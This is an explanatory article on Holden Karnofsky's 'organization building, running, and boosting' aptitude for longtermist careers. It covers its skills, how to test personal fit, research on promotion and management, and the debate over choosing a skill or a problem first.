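# Holden Karnofsky's "organization building, running, and boosting" aptitude for longtermist careers

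## What the aptitude is and where it comes from

"Organization building, running, and boosting", or the organization-building aptitude for short, is the set of skills that help an organization do its work well, whatever that work is. They include managing people, running projects, hiring, raising money, and keeping the accounts. Holden Karnofsky, an American philanthropy executive who now works on AI safety, named the aptitude in "My current impressions on career choice for longtermists", an essay he published on the Effective Altruism Forum in June 2021. The essay is a guide to nine kinds of skill, which he called aptitudes, and it lists this one first.

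Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Some of them are longtermists, who regard improving the long-run future as a key moral priority of our time. Many longtermists work on dangers that could cut that future short, such as pandemics or badly controlled AI. Karnofsky addressed the essay to longtermists. One reader found this unwelcoming and pointed out that the first five aptitudes are just as relevant to people who want to do good in other ways. Karnofsky replied that he had written for longtermists because he was focused on longtermism himself and thought career choice was most frustrating there. He had thought much of his advice might apply more widely, but had not been sure enough to claim it.

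Karnofsky had spent most of his working life building organizations. He took an early job at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates because its staff made predictions about the economy and he wanted to be able to do that too. In 2007 he and a colleague there, Elie Hassenfeld, founded GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most effective ones. Later he co-founded and ran Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. In January 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic. According to the Berkman Klein Center's short biography, *Holden Karnofsky*, his main task there is designing the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. He led development of the policy's third version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

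Two of Karnofsky's ties bear on his career advice. Open Philanthropy was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, and he was offering an alternative to its approach. The host said so when introducing the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass* (August 2021). His wife, Daniela Amodei, is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband to work on the company’s AI*). So he has had a stake in whether such organizations find good staff, first as a funder and employer and now also through his family.

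### Causes, paths and aptitudes

Karnofsky suggested that people who want a useful career start from an aptitude, a cluster of skills they can build in many jobs, including jobs with no link to effective altruism, and later use on many problems. His main reason was that people can usually tell whether they are good at a kind of work long before they can tell whether a career plan will succeed. People can also start from a cause, meaning a problem area such as AI safety or pandemic prevention, or from a path, a planned sequence of jobs that leads to a particular role, often on a particular cause. In its notes to the interview, 80,000 Hours wrote that its staff often talk in terms of paths, partly because people seem to prefer the most concrete advice they can get.

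In the interview, Karnofsky asked listeners to imagine two project managers. One hopes to learn skills that will lead to a project management job at an effective altruist organization. The other has no plan beyond getting good at project management and seeing whether it suits them. Twenty years later, effective altruist organizations don't need project managers, but an AI lab outside the movement has an unusual job that nobody could have foreseen. It takes many of the same skills as project management, and a valued employee there gets a voice in some of the key issues. The first manager's plan has failed, while the second has spent those years on what Karnofsky considers the right question, "Am I good at this, or should I switch to another aptitude?"

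The story illustrates the distinction vividly but does little to support it. Karnofsky chose a future in which the plan fails, and after twenty years of managing projects, the planner could presumably apply for the unusual job too. The two people would differ in practice only if the planner had turned down good training because it wasn't part of the plan, or had stayed in project management despite being bad at it.

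Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Karnofsky, found the line between an aptitude and a path blurry. Someone who takes a project management job and judges their success by whether colleagues think they are flourishing already seems to be starting a project management career. Karnofsky conceded that it was "somewhat of a fuzzy distinction". A path, as he uses the word, has a specific endpoint, defined by the kind of organization, the problem and the role. The distinction mostly disappears in careers with well-marked stages, an early entry point and plenty of people to tell newcomers how they are doing. Academia is his usual example, and his essay also includes information security. The distinction matters more when nobody can tell where a career will end up, and he thinks most people's best guess about their own position in ten years is wrong. Much organizational work is unpredictable in this way,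 though law and accounting have well-marked stages.

Wiblin also asked how an aptitude differs from career capital, 80,000 Hours' term for anything that puts a person in a better position to get a job with impact later, such as skills, contacts, credibility and savings. Karnofsky answered that an aptitude is one kind of career capital, but he wanted to add a question that people early in their careers can act on. Someone deciding whether to be a project manager, a researcher or a communicator can find jobs of each kind and can probably get one. Choosing a cause often leaves open what sort of job to apply for.

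The nine aptitudes in the essay are organization building, political and bureaucratic work, research on core longtermist topics, communication, entrepreneurship, community building, software engineering, information security, and academia. Karnofsky expected he had missed some.

### The twelve skills

Karnofsky defined the organization-building aptitude as bringing "generally useful" skills to an organization, meaning skills that could help many different organizations reach many different objectives. Hiring well is one example, since a software company and a malaria charity both need it, whereas knowing how to judge a malaria trial is too specialized to count, even if the charity depends on it.

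The essay contains a plain list of twelve entries. Sorted by what they do for an organization, they come out roughly as follows.

- Direction and delivery: executive leadership sets goals for the whole organization, enforces them and settles the budget. Business operations and project management turn the goals into objectives and measures that people can work to. People management, which Karnofsky lists together with coaching other managers, gets good work out of individuals.
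- Staff: recruiting brings people in, and human resources looks after the terms on which they work.
- Money and reputation: fundraising and marketing win donors or customers, while corporate communications and public relations deal with what outsiders hear.
- Daily running: office management, events management, and assistant and administrative work keep things moving and free up other people's time.
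- Books and law: finance and accounting track the money, and corporate law keeps the organization within the rules.

The list ranges from chief executive to office assistant, and few people could do, or would enjoy, every role on it. Effective altruists often call most of this work "operations" and contrast it with "research". One reader of the essay thought that people planning their careers would often do better to replace both words with finer categories. The list is a reasonable start on finer categories for operations.

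Karnofsky noted that some management jobs require specialized skills, while others need only management skills. A person with two aptitudes can sometimes fill a specialized job. In his example, a reasonably strong software engineer who is also a reasonably strong manager may contribute more by managing engineers than by doing either job alone. He preferred that people early in their careers start with one aptitude, rather than training for two at once, and add another when they notice that it would complement the first.

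Karnofsky named four people as examples of the aptitude: Beth Jones, then director of operations at Open Philanthropy; Max Dalton and Joan Gass of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement's groups and conferences; and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. He said he had focused on executives and kept the list short, and that he could have included a large percentage of everyone working at longtermist organizations. He could also have included people at organizations that are not explicitly longtermist but do work that matters from a longtermist perspective. All four of his examples worked at organizations within or close to the movement, and he did not say where any of them had learned the job. They show where the aptitude can lead, but they are not evidence for the claim that makes it attractive, that a person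 can build it somewhere unrelated and bring it along later.

### Where to learn it

Karnofsky says a person can develop each specialty at just about any organization that needs it. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described a project manager who also manages people well, gets better at both in a technology company, and then moves to an AI lab. The manager brings these skills to the lab despite having had no earlier job in the cause.

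Early work in one specialty often gives people some exposure to others, so they can try several. An assistant who helps with a conference may go on to run events and then take on hiring. Karnofsky thought corporate communications, finance and accounting, and law were probably the least open to this kind of movement. He gave no reason, but the obvious one for accounting and law is that employers expect formal training, which also makes it harder to change direction. Someone drawn to those fields has to decide earlier than someone who starts in general operations.

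Karnofsky was "especially positive" about joining promising organizations that are small but growing, where newcomers often get to try many different tasks and see many sides of what makes an organization succeed. These jobs can be an especially good way to gain experience managing people and projects, skills he thought were in demand almost everywhere. Growth probably matters as much as small size, because an organization that stays small may offer variety but has no new staff for a junior employee to manage. He suggested taking whatever role is available, staying flexible and concentrating on helping the organization succeed. That way, people can discover which specialty suits them while getting better at it.

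### Where the aptitude ends

In a footnote to the essay, Karnofsky excluded research roles and other "idiosyncratic" jobs at effective altruist organizations. The aptitude therefore depends on the kind of work rather than the employer. Open Philanthropy's director of operations has the organization-building aptitude, while a researcher in the same office has a different one. In the same footnote, Karnofsky acknowledged an overlap with what 80,000 Hours had written about working at effective altruist organizations. He differed in emphasis, treating work at an outside organization as more than training for a job inside the movement. Helping that organization succeed can itself be the contribution if its work is important.

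Political and bureaucratic work is harder to tell apart from organization building, because a government official and an operations director may do much the same tasks. Karnofsky distinguished them by purpose. In the long run, an organization builder helps an organization whose mission they share achieve its existing goals. A person with the political aptitude rises within a government, or an institution such as the World Bank, and uses the position to give longtermist goals more weight there. His own example of the two project managers involves both purposes. The job at the AI lab was valuable because it came with a say in key issues, and using that say to influence what the lab does is closer to politics than to operations. The same skills can evidently serve either purpose, and someone who only partly shares their employer's aims may need to be good at both kinds of work.

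Entrepreneurs, in Karnofsky's sense, found an organization and set out to hire and manage people and shape a culture so that the organization will still function after they leave. He left aside people who start one mainly to have independence for their own research. The daily work overlaps heavily with executive leadership, and he noted that someone who takes the top job later sometimes does much of the entrepreneurial work. But founders have to handle many duties "just well enough", with little training or guidance, and he thought the role best suited people who could hardly imagine working on anything else. He suggested that people without a strong vision for a new organization take a job where they could learn, among other things, how organizations work. Organization building is one such job, and people who do it may later notice a gap worth filling.

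Elsewhere the categories overlap. Corporate communications is one of the twelve organizational skills, but Karnofsky also recommended it as training for communicators, and in the interview he counted communications jobs as organization building only "if you stretch it a little bit". The Centre for Effective Altruism provided examples of both organization builders and community builders (people who bring others together around shared goals).

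One reader proposed adding an aptitude for negotiating and handling conflicting interests. It would cover knowing one's own interests in a dispute, understanding what other parties want beyond what they can put into words, translating between groups that talk past each other, and devising settlements. The reader imagined a longtermist AI company in 2050 that believes it could build a transformative system if it had ten to a hundred times its present resources. The existing aptitudes would cover founding the company, running it smoothly, writing its software and doing its research. None of them centrally covers how it should approach its investors, the American and Chinese governments and the big technology companies, all of whom want different things. The reader also suspected that a shortage of this skill was one reason some effective altruist organizations had not always been well run,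 but warned that the idea was tentative and not yet fit to use as advice.

Karnofsky agreed with most of this. He had tried to list aptitudes that people can test early, stick with if things go well, and reliably build a career around. He thought negotiation was more of a "secondary" aptitude that often develops as a person moves up through organizational or political work, although he accepted that people can deliberately cultivate it to some degree. On that view, a junior operations hire doesn't need to train as a negotiator first, but should expect to need the skill to reach a senior post.

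## How to test one's fit, and how research differs

Karnofsky's case for starting from an aptitude depends on people finding out early whether they are good at it. For organization building, his test is roughly "How generically strong is your performance?" Raises, promotions and performance reviews count as evidence. He thinks one of the best signs is that a person's closest colleagues are enthusiastic about them and would give them a glowing reference. Their praise is stronger evidence if they and the organization are impressive.

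None of this evidence concerns longtermism, which Karnofsky regards as an advantage. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that people who don't share one's "weird views" can still tell whether one is succeeding. For instance, a finance director with no opinion about the long-run future can see that a new hire closes the accounts on time. However, an operations manager who thrives at an AI organization learns only that operations suits them, and little about whether AI is the right cause.

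When Wiblin asked why an aptitude should be easier to judge than a path, Karnofsky answered, "I'm not really sure why I think that, to be honest." He suggested that doing well in the first year of a 20-year plan is little evidence of how year 15 will go, whereas a project manager who keeps earning raises and praise will probably go on improving. That prediction assumes that success in a junior job carries over to a senior one, an assumption economists have tested in other industries.

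Karnofsky thinks that performance matters more than mission early on, provided the work is reasonably enjoyable and sustainable. This applies even to people who do well at a company but feel they are wasting their time because its mission doesn't interest them. Mission deserves more weight once they have a stable sense of what they are good at and are no longer improving quickly.

80,000 Hours' *Organisation building*, a guide to much the same skills, lists more specific signs. People are probably on track if they are promoted within their first two years, receive excellent reviews, take on more and more responsibility, or get offers from organizations they would like to join. They can also ask their superiors for an honest assessment. It is a good sign if a superior puts them in the top 10% of people they can imagine doing the job.

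Another sign is that they multiply their boss's time by 2 to 20, depending on the role. 80,000 Hours doesn't explain how to calculate this, but it presumably means that each hour the boss spends briefing them saves the boss 2 to 20 hours. An assistant who needs an hour of instructions to book travel that the boss could have booked in an hour fails this test, even if the bookings are good.

Some traits may predict fit before any of these signs appear. 80,000 Hours looks for people who often notice how things could run more efficiently, hate avoidable errors, manage their own time well and can keep track of complex projects. Learning quickly and paying attention to detail also help. In one example from the guide, someone receives yet another request for access to a document. Instead of just granting it, they wonder why the colleague didn't already have access and change how the organization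 shares files.

People who recognize themselves in this description can start with small tests, such as talking to someone at an organization they might join, volunteering for a short project or doing an internship. If those go well, they might commit to a job for 2 to 24 months and be ready to switch if they aren't on track. Missing the milestones doesn't prove a poor fit, because the problem may be the organization or the boss.

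An even easier first step is to spend an hour thinking about one's fit. Akash, an admirer of Karnofsky's essay, led a 45- to 60-minute exercise for students and people early in their careers at a conference on existential risk, and published it as *Reflect on Your Career Aptitudes (Exercise)*. Participants write down the problems they consider most important and the skills that would solve them. They imagine a highly skilled version of themselves in five years, list what they are good at now, and choose skills to develop. Finally, they think of quick tests for the next few weeks and people they could ask for advice. Akash starts with problems and works back to skills, which is the reverse of Karnofsky's order. The closing questions are probably the most useful, because they lead participants to get evidence from tests and other people.

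### The research test

The aptitude for research on core longtermist topics is skill at correctly answering questions that guide action, such as how likely a particular catastrophe is or how a funder should divide money between causes. Karnofsky, who knew this aptitude well, considered it one of the hardest to succeed at because it requires so much self-direction. Testing one's fit for it differs from testing one's fit for organization building at almost every step.

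| | Organization building | Research |
|---|---|---|
| How to start | Take almost any job that uses one of the skills | Investigate a question independently, or find a job or degree that trains judgment |
| Who gives feedback | Managers and close colleagues, whatever their worldview | Readers who know the topic, and the researcher's own judgment |
| Milestones | Raises, promotions, good reviews, glowing references | Regular output, several new and important points, agreement from respected readers, useful contacts |
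| Time needed | A trial of 2 to 24 months, with promotion within two years as a good sign, according to 80,000 Hours | About one year full-time, or two to three years at one day a week, in Karnofsky's estimate |
| Self-direction | Helpful, but an employer supplies most of the tasks | Essential from the start |
| Growth with seniority | Fairly steady, as responsibilities increase | Less steady |

For independent research, Karnofsky suggests picking a question, going deep enough to form a view from one's own reasoning, writing it up transparently, and discussing it on a site such as LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum. Beginners don't have to be original. He had found that writing out even a widely accepted view in detail tends to expose points of confusion, some of which are worth pursuing. Beginners can also review an influential paper, publish forecasts with explanations, or critique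 GiveWell's cost-effectiveness analyses. People who would rather learn in a salaried job can look for one that involves difficult judgment calls, such as predicting markets, as Karnofsky's job at Bridgewater did.

He expected the first milestone, finding the time and producing something, to be the hardest for many people. He therefore counted time from when someone sets it aside and intends to use it, including months when they fail to write. His estimate of one full-time year is for people with an excellent fit, and he called it a very rough guess. He thought a year at one day a week would achieve more than a fifth as much as a full-time year, because ideas develop in the background between sessions.

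The later milestones for researchers are less objective than a raise. Researchers judge for themselves whether they have made several points that are new, valid and reasonably important. They then look for agreement from at least several people whose judgment they respect and who have thought seriously about the topic. Another sign is making contacts who may lead to funding or a job, though these contacts need not come from the main organizations in the field. Karnofsky allowed for "dissidents" whom those organizations ignore or resent but whose work other people notice and offer to help. This is fair to dissidents, but it makes failure harder to recognize, because a researcher the leading organizations ignore may be ahead of them or just wrong.

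One reader asked how researchers develop as they become more senior, given that the blogger Scott Alexander seemed to be doing about the same thing as eight years earlier. Karnofsky expected many researchers to get better at tackling vague questions, which are often the important ones, answering them efficiently, and explaining the answers. Some would also hire and train other researchers, and would then need the organization-building aptitude too. But he thought others would have their best insights early and find it harder to innovate as their field matured. He guessed that people who answer questions would improve more steadily than people who come up with new ones.

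### One person, both tests

Suppose Hannah, a 24-year-old, works four days a week as an office assistant at a software company with forty staff and spends her Fridays on research. In March she notices that every new employee asks her for the same six documents, so she changes the sharing settings and the requests stop. In August her manager lets her organize the hiring of two support staff. In December she gets a small raise and a good review. She asks her manager how she compares with other people he could imagine in the job. He puts her in the top quarter and adds that she waits too long to tell him when something is going wrong. The top quarter is below the 80,000 Hours mark, but she has several signs that she is doing well and one clear thing to work on.

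On Fridays she tries to estimate the odds of a nuclear winter this century. Karnofsky used this as an example of a question that grows as one works on it, since the answer depends on the odds of a nuclear war, how much soot each weapon would send up, and many other things. By June she has forty pages of notes and nothing to publish. She narrows the question to soot and posts an essay in October. It gets five comments, one of which points out a serious mistake, and her corrected version persuades two readers she respects. She has nearly reached the first milestone. Given that she spends one day a week on this, Karnofsky would allow her another year or two.

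By December, Hannah has a fairly clear idea of whether operations work suits her, but she still can't tell whether research does. This is partly because she spent four times as many days on the job. Her manager also had a reason to judge her work, because he was paying for it, while nobody was waiting for her essay about soot. Someone in her position could drift into operations just because encouragement comes sooner there.

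Hannah should also be careful not to generalize too far from the work she has tested. Max Daniel, the reader who wanted finer categories than "research" and "operations", thought that which of the two to choose was not a great question to ask. Estimating soot is poor preparation for deciding which cause deserves more money, and someone who sorts out document access may or may not be able to manage people. 80,000 Hours also distinguishes between organizational roles. A chief operating officer or events manager needs stronger social skills, whereas finance staff need basic quantitative skills and perhaps more conscientiousness. Hannah might do better to ask whether to try more hiring or more empirical research on a narrow question.

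### Whether conventional success is a good sign

Daniel also welcomed the essay's emphasis on conventional success. Linch, another reader, found it hard to reconcile with the experience of longtermists Linch knew. Linch estimated that more than 60% of those with PhDs from top programs regretted completing them, and more than 80% of those with medical degrees regretted theirs. Linch suggested several possible explanations. Many of these friends were researchers, for whom conventional success might be a weaker signal. Karnofsky might have had a much higher standard in mind than finishing a good PhD. Or the friends might be wrong to regret their degrees.

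Karnofsky replied that he had not meant to recommend collecting impressive credentials. He was skeptical of advanced degrees unless someone was confident they wanted a career that required one. For organization building, he had emphasized raises, promotions and good relationships, which are conventional goals but may mean little to someone who doesn't know the workplace.

Daniel also said he had misdescribed his own view. He cared more about whether a person is learning a lot, often works near the limit of what they know how to do, and has colleagues who can't think of anyone better at some particular skill. A PhD student with a poor adviser, or with tasks that are too easy or too narrow, can finish the degree without any of this. He still took Linch's figures as a reason to be somewhat more skeptical of his intuition.

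The figures are only Linch's impression of an unstated number of friends, and they measure regret rather than ability. A doctor may have shown talent at medical school and still wish she had spent those years on something else. His friends' regret is a good reason to think hard before starting a long degree, but it is weak evidence about whether a manager's strong review is misleading.

Linch also questioned how much steady preparation outstanding work requires, citing early cryptocurrency traders and amateurs who made good forecasts during the pandemic. Karnofsky agreed that people can succeed quickly in new and neglected fields, and he considered AI safety research in 2021 to be one. But he expected many opportunities in a crisis to depend on years of preparation, including those for people who know how to run large projects and organizations.

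Evidence on success at work is better, though it comes from ordinary companies. *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (Benson, Li and Shue, 2019) tested an idea from a 1969 satirical book, that firms promote people who excel at their current jobs even when others would make better managers. The study used records of 38,843 salespeople, 1,553 of whom became managers, at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011. It measured each manager's performance by comparing what the same subordinates sold under that manager and under others.

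Salespeople who sold twice as much as colleagues at the same firm were 32% more likely to be promoted in a given month. But managers who had sold twice as much before their promotion lowered each subordinate's sales by 6.1%. This relationship was statistically weak across all promotions and somewhat stronger among managers who took over a team they had not belonged to.

The comparison is flawed because firms presumably promoted weak sellers only when they saw some other talent in them. Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline cases, people who became managers only because their firm was promoting many others that month. Among them, the weakest third of sellers made the best managers and the strongest third made the worst. If sales performance made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time.

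They estimated that subordinates would sell about 30% more if firms always promoted the team member with the most managerial potential. The estimate leaves out the motivation salespeople would lose if selling well no longer led to promotion, so the firms were not necessarily making a mistake. For someone trying to learn whether they would manage well, a promotion is an imperfect sign, because it may partly reward past work and also depends on how many people the firm is promoting. Because a growing company may promote more people, those who follow Karnofsky's advice to join a small, growing one should probably discount an early promotion a little.

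It is unclear how far the result applies to operations. Selling is often solitary, while a junior project manager already does some of a senior one's work, so I expect a smaller gap between junior and senior jobs in operations, though there is no firm evidence on this.

 

Benson and colleagues also found that salespeople who shared credit with more colleagues tended to become better managers, although this result was not always statistically significant. Firms were less likely to promote these salespeople. Close colleagues would know who shares credit, which gives some support to Karnofsky's preference for references over measures such as sales figures.

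Other research gives more support to promotion as a signal. Minni (2025), in *Making the Invisible Hand Visible*, studied 200,000 white-collar workers and 30,000 managers at one multinational over ten years. She classed managers as good if they had risen quickly, and used the company's rotation of managers between teams to see how workers fared under them. Good managers moved people into jobs that suited them better, with lasting gains in productivity and career progress. According to an earlier abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The value of good management, and also talent allocation* (2025), these workers earned 30% more after seven years.

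The two studies are compatible because high sales are one measure of performance in one job, whereas a fast rise through a company usually reflects several judgments by different people. According to Advisory Board's *The leadership skill that sets great managers apart* (2025), Minni wrote that early promotion tends to accompany salary growth and outstanding ratings from colleagues at all levels. That is close to the mixture of evidence Karnofsky recommends, though the one multinational studied may be better than most companies at choosing whom to promote.

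Wanting to manage seems to be a poor sign. In *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (2025), Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues randomly assigned managers to several teams in a laboratory experiment and measured what each manager contributed. People who chose to be managers did worse than people who got the role at random. An earlier draft, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), attributed this partly to overconfidence, especially about social skills. Skill at economic decisions predicted good management, while demographic characteristics did not. Participants who managed well in the laboratory were also substantially more likely to win promotions in their real careers, according to LinkedIn data.

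These findings are a reason not to rely on self-assessment, including 80,000 Hours' list of traits and Akash's instruction not to be humble. To test whether she could manage people, Hannah could ask to supervise the two support staff for a few months and then find out what they thought of it.

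## Whether to choose a skill first or a problem first

Suppose Hannah supervises the two support staff for a few months and turns out to be good at it. Karnofsky would usually tell her to keep building that skill wherever she learns fastest, rather than first decide which problem matters most and take whatever job brings her closer to it.

Karnofsky's starting point is that people are bad at predicting their own careers. He said in the 80,000 Hours interview that if he had gone into AI at 23, he would have worked on frameworks that turned out not to be very useful, rather than on deep learning, the method behind today's systems. A problem can also come to look less important, or have no openings when someone is ready to help. A good manager still knows how to manage when any of these things happens.

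Karnofsky's example of building a skill first is Daniela Amodei, who spent a long time at technology companies, tried different things, became good at managing people in growing organizations, and then took that skill into AI. He doubted that things would have gone nearly as well if she had been in AI from the beginning. Her career shows that a skill can carry over, but it is one success story, told by her husband, and she had an unusually good contact in the field, her brother Dario, an AI researcher. Karnofsky also noted that when she started out, hardly any companies combined technology and AI, as some did by 2021. Someone starting now could learn to manage at an AI company, so there is less need to learn elsewhere first.

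Karnofsky wrote in the essay that "variance within aptitudes probably mostly swamps variance between them", meaning that how good people are at their work usually matters more than which of the nine aptitudes they picked. He thought employers wanted incredible people far more than great ones, and great ones far more than good ones. People who excel also get to know others who excel. Karnofsky observed that AI companies want impressive people on their boards, and that many of those people spent most of their careers outside AI.

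When Wiblin asked what he based this on, Karnofsky said that he mostly looks at people who are doing great things and asks how they got there. That method leaves out everyone who built a skill and never found an important use for it. Wiblin also knew many people, himself included, who had taken a job for its impact early on and done well. Karnofsky replied that there is often little difference between taking a job for its impact and taking it to build skills, because effective altruism was small and growing, which made it a good place to do both. He may be right, but in that case the same careers support both kinds of advice.

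### The 2014 interviews

Karnofsky had been making this argument since at least January 2014, when Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, interviewed him for the organization's *Holden Karnofsky on the importance of personal fit*. By fit he meant a person's chances of eventually excelling in a role if they work hard at it. He thought careers lock people into roles rather than causes. A great salesperson at a tobacco company can become a charity fundraiser at any time, but would struggle to become great at something other than selling. A different cause may also be more important after ten years.

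He also thought that most social impact comes from rare "home-runs", usually by people at the top of their field who notice something others have missed. He cited Norman Borlaug, the crop scientist behind the Green Revolution. He doubted that any analysis beforehand would have picked agricultural research as the most important cause, though he conceded that it might have been a contender.

In a second interview that August, *Holden Karnofsky on cause selection* (80,000 Hours, 2014), Karnofsky argued that fit may often outweigh the general effectiveness of a cause. He added that the best causes for donors and job seekers can differ, because a cause short of money may be an excellent place to give but a hard place to find a job.

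Others gave similar advice before Karnofsky's 2021 essay. *The career and the community* (2019) urged most effective altruists to spend their first few years building career capital, and blamed social dynamics for pushing new graduates toward jobs at the movement's organizations. Its author admitted that many of its claims were unsubstantiated.

### The variance claim in numbers

Invented numbers help show what the variance claim requires. Suppose a year of acceptable operations work at an organization with an important mission does 1 unit of good, and research does 50% more good than operations work at every level of performance.

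| Performance | Operations | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 1 | 1.5 |
| Good | 3 | 4.5 |
| Great | 10 | 15 |
| Outstanding | 30 | 45 |

The best people in either field achieve 30 times as much as the acceptable ones, while switching fields changes output by only 50%. If Hannah would be great at operations but only good at research, she should choose operations, where she would produce 10 units a year instead of 4.5.

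If research is instead worth five times as much as operations at every level, good research is worth 15 units, and she should choose it over great operations work. She should follow her talent only if her performance advantage is larger than the difference in value between the fields. Here, great work is worth 3.3 times as much as good work, so she should choose research if it is worth more than 3.3 times as much as operations.

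Karnofsky accepted that there is such a limit. He would send someone into basketball if they were going to be the league's most valuable player and would otherwise barely finish a PhD in AI. In almost all real cases, he would choose AI research over basketball. He also steered people away from very popular jobs, such as many in entertainment, where beginners are easy to replace.

The claim is also less useful to someone who would be equally good at everything. People's performance can differ 30-fold even if each person does about equally well in every field, in which case the more valuable field is the obvious choice. Todd nearly raised this objection in 2014 when he pointed out that the best-established predictors of success, such as IQ, conscientiousness and grit, apply to most jobs, and that he had tried three options without learning which he would be best at. Karnofsky suspected that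 general traits were just easier to study. He described himself as creative and willing to rock the boat but not much of a diplomat. Uneven strengths like these probably matter a good deal when choosing between operations and research, but less when choosing between recruiting and project management.

Hannah also doesn't know how well she would perform in either field. Suppose that in each she has a 40% chance of being acceptable, 30% of being good, 20% of being great and 10% of being outstanding. If research is again worth 50% more than operations at the same level of performance, she would produce an average of 6.3 units in operations and 9.45 in research. She should choose research, even though performance varies enormously within both fields.

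Then she has a good year in operations, and her odds there improve to 10%, 30%, 40% and 20%. Her average rises to 11 units, which puts operations ahead. But if research were worth twice as much as operations, her average there would be 12.6 units, and she should still prefer research. Her good year raised the value of operations by about 75%, so it can make up for a difference between the fields of at most about 75%. How far she should follow her talent therefore depends on how much she can learn from early signs, which is much less than the full 30-fold spread.

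In the 2021 interview, Karnofsky asked whether "the predictable variance" between causes or paths could exceed the variance in how well someone will perform. He answered that it usually can't, or that the two are at least competitive. But he applied "predictable" only to the differences between causes or paths. A fair comparison would also count only the part of a person's future performance that they can foresee.

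It is also unclear how widely performance varies in organizational work. In research the spread is very wide, at least by citations, with the top 0.1% of papers receiving about 1,000 times as many as the median. Benson and colleagues estimated a gain of only 30% from choosing sales managers better. An executive who sets the direction of a whole organization may matter far more than a sales manager, but for most of the twelve skills the claim of a very wide spread rests on Karnofsky's impression.

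### The case for starting with the problem

In its guide to organization-building skills, 80,000 Hours calls the problem someone works on "probably the biggest driver" of their impact. Even within global health, the philosopher Toby Ord's comparison found that moving money from the median program to the best one produced about 60 times as much benefit. An accountant of average ability at the best program might therefore do more good than a brilliant one at the median program.

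This is compatible with Karnofsky's claim, which compares aptitudes, not problems. Hannah can choose operations because she is good at it and then choose pandemic prevention because it matters most. The guide discusses the choice of problem after explaining how to build the skills. The two approaches conflict mainly in her first several years, when she has to decide whether to learn at an unrelated company or get close to the problem right away.

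Wiblin argued that getting close to a problem early has a practical advantage, because getting into a field such as AI or biosecurity depends on having experience with the subject and knowing people in it. Karnofsky agreed for some roles. A policy adviser on AI must study AI at some point, though perhaps not in the first job. He thought managers could do without such expertise, and he knew biologists and physicists who had become excellent AI scientists remarkably quickly. 80,000 Hours puts more weight on subject knowledge for managers. It writes in its guide that organizations working on its recommended problems usually hire people who already know the subject. But it adds that these organizations have little time to train beginners, so spending a few years at an employer without much impact can easily be worth it.

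Suppose Hannah joins a small biosecurity organization now, gets little training, and does good work worth 3 units a year for 20 years, or 60 in total. If she first spends five years at a well-run software company, becomes great, and then moves to biosecurity, she can produce 10 units a year for the remaining 15 years, or 150 in total. The software company is the better choice if she has more than a 40% chance of making that move. Wiblin's filters lower that chance, as do a comfortable salary and a fading interest in biosecurity. Karnofsky gave no estimate of how many people who set out to build a skill elsewhere eventually apply it to an important problem.

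Wiblin also worried about people who will never be exceptional. Someone who could do good work on an important problem might instead concentrate on whatever they do best, and miss out on both that problem and the opportunities open to exceptional people. Karnofsky replied that the argument also applies at lower levels of skill, since being good is better than being okay and brings better contacts. He added that he was recommending a choice among the aptitudes on his list, all of which seemed important to him, and not among all possible talents. The second reply is stronger, though in making it Karnofsky concedes that people should think about usefulness before fit.

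Some effective altruists advise students to start with the most important thing and rule it out only for good reason. One advocate of this rule had urged more students to try technical AI safety research, but later decided that this research looked less tractable than before and that governance looked more tractable. A student who had taken the advice might have trained for the wrong job. Karnofsky's approach works better when views change like this.

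Karnofsky still wanted people to give the problem some weight. He thought someone who shares his view of AI's importance and is offered two exciting jobs, one of them in AI, should take the AI job even if it is somewhat less exciting. They should turn it down only if it is dull and would teach them little. Wiblin said that some readers of 80,000 Hours had gone into consulting to build career capital when they could already have become AI safety researchers. The organization now told such people to go straight into the research, and Karnofsky generally agreed.

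### Carrying on as normal

About six months after first reading the essay, one reader wrote that it had probably been "net-negative" for their life plans. It had led them to think they could carry on much as before, with a slight focus on a few aptitudes. They thought it better to work out which skills would help the future go well and then learn those. They argued that Karnofsky's approach might suit a large audience, but that exceptional people should aim at their goals more directly and take bigger risks. They were also suspicious of advice about changing the world that left someone doing what they had already planned.

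Karnofsky said he was often just giving people permission to do what they wanted. He thought this was valuable because he had seen people force themselves into a job that looked good on paper, burn out, and end up in the work they could have chosen at the start. His answer helps someone who is about to take a job they will hate, but not someone who is comfortable and looking for a reason to stay where they are, which seems closer to the reader's situation. The same reader admitted to not investing enough in their own skills since then, so the alternative had drawbacks too.

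Linch, who had questioned how much steady preparation outstanding work requires, expected a crisis to favor people who are generally competent and willing to drop everything for work outside their specialty. On that view, people should prepare by practicing on smaller emergencies instead of advancing steadily in a competitive profession. Karnofsky thought that dropping everything takes readiness but not much practice, and that most people would be better prepared by building an aptitude.

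Max Daniel doubted that willingness was enough. He thought spotting an opportunity and upending one's life for it were skills that improve with practice, and that the successful cryptocurrency traders he knew of had been world-class at something relevant beforehand. Linch largely agreed, but knew some traders who had mostly just flown back and forth to Korea to get around limits on moving money. The disagreement is fairly small for organization builders. A new emergency project needs someone who can hire twenty people in a month, and a person who has done that before has a clear advantage, provided they are free to leave their job.

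### If the right job never comes

Many people who build a skill will never find direct work that uses it, so Karnofsky's essay includes ways to help from any job. People can donate, introduce friends to longtermist ideas without being pushy, and improve community events by attending and pointing out problems. He also lists raising children, a little awkwardly, because he thinks it probably makes the long-run future better.

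The most demanding item is readiness to switch. Karnofsky imagined a successful person who hears that their work matters after all, but that they would have to join a strange organization, take a huge pay cut and perhaps move. Most people would be too comfortable to accept. To accept, they would probably need savings, some mental preparation, and enough contact with other longtermists not to feel lost among them. He thought a successful person who is ready to switch often had a higher expected impact than someone struggling to keep a job that everyone in the movement admires.

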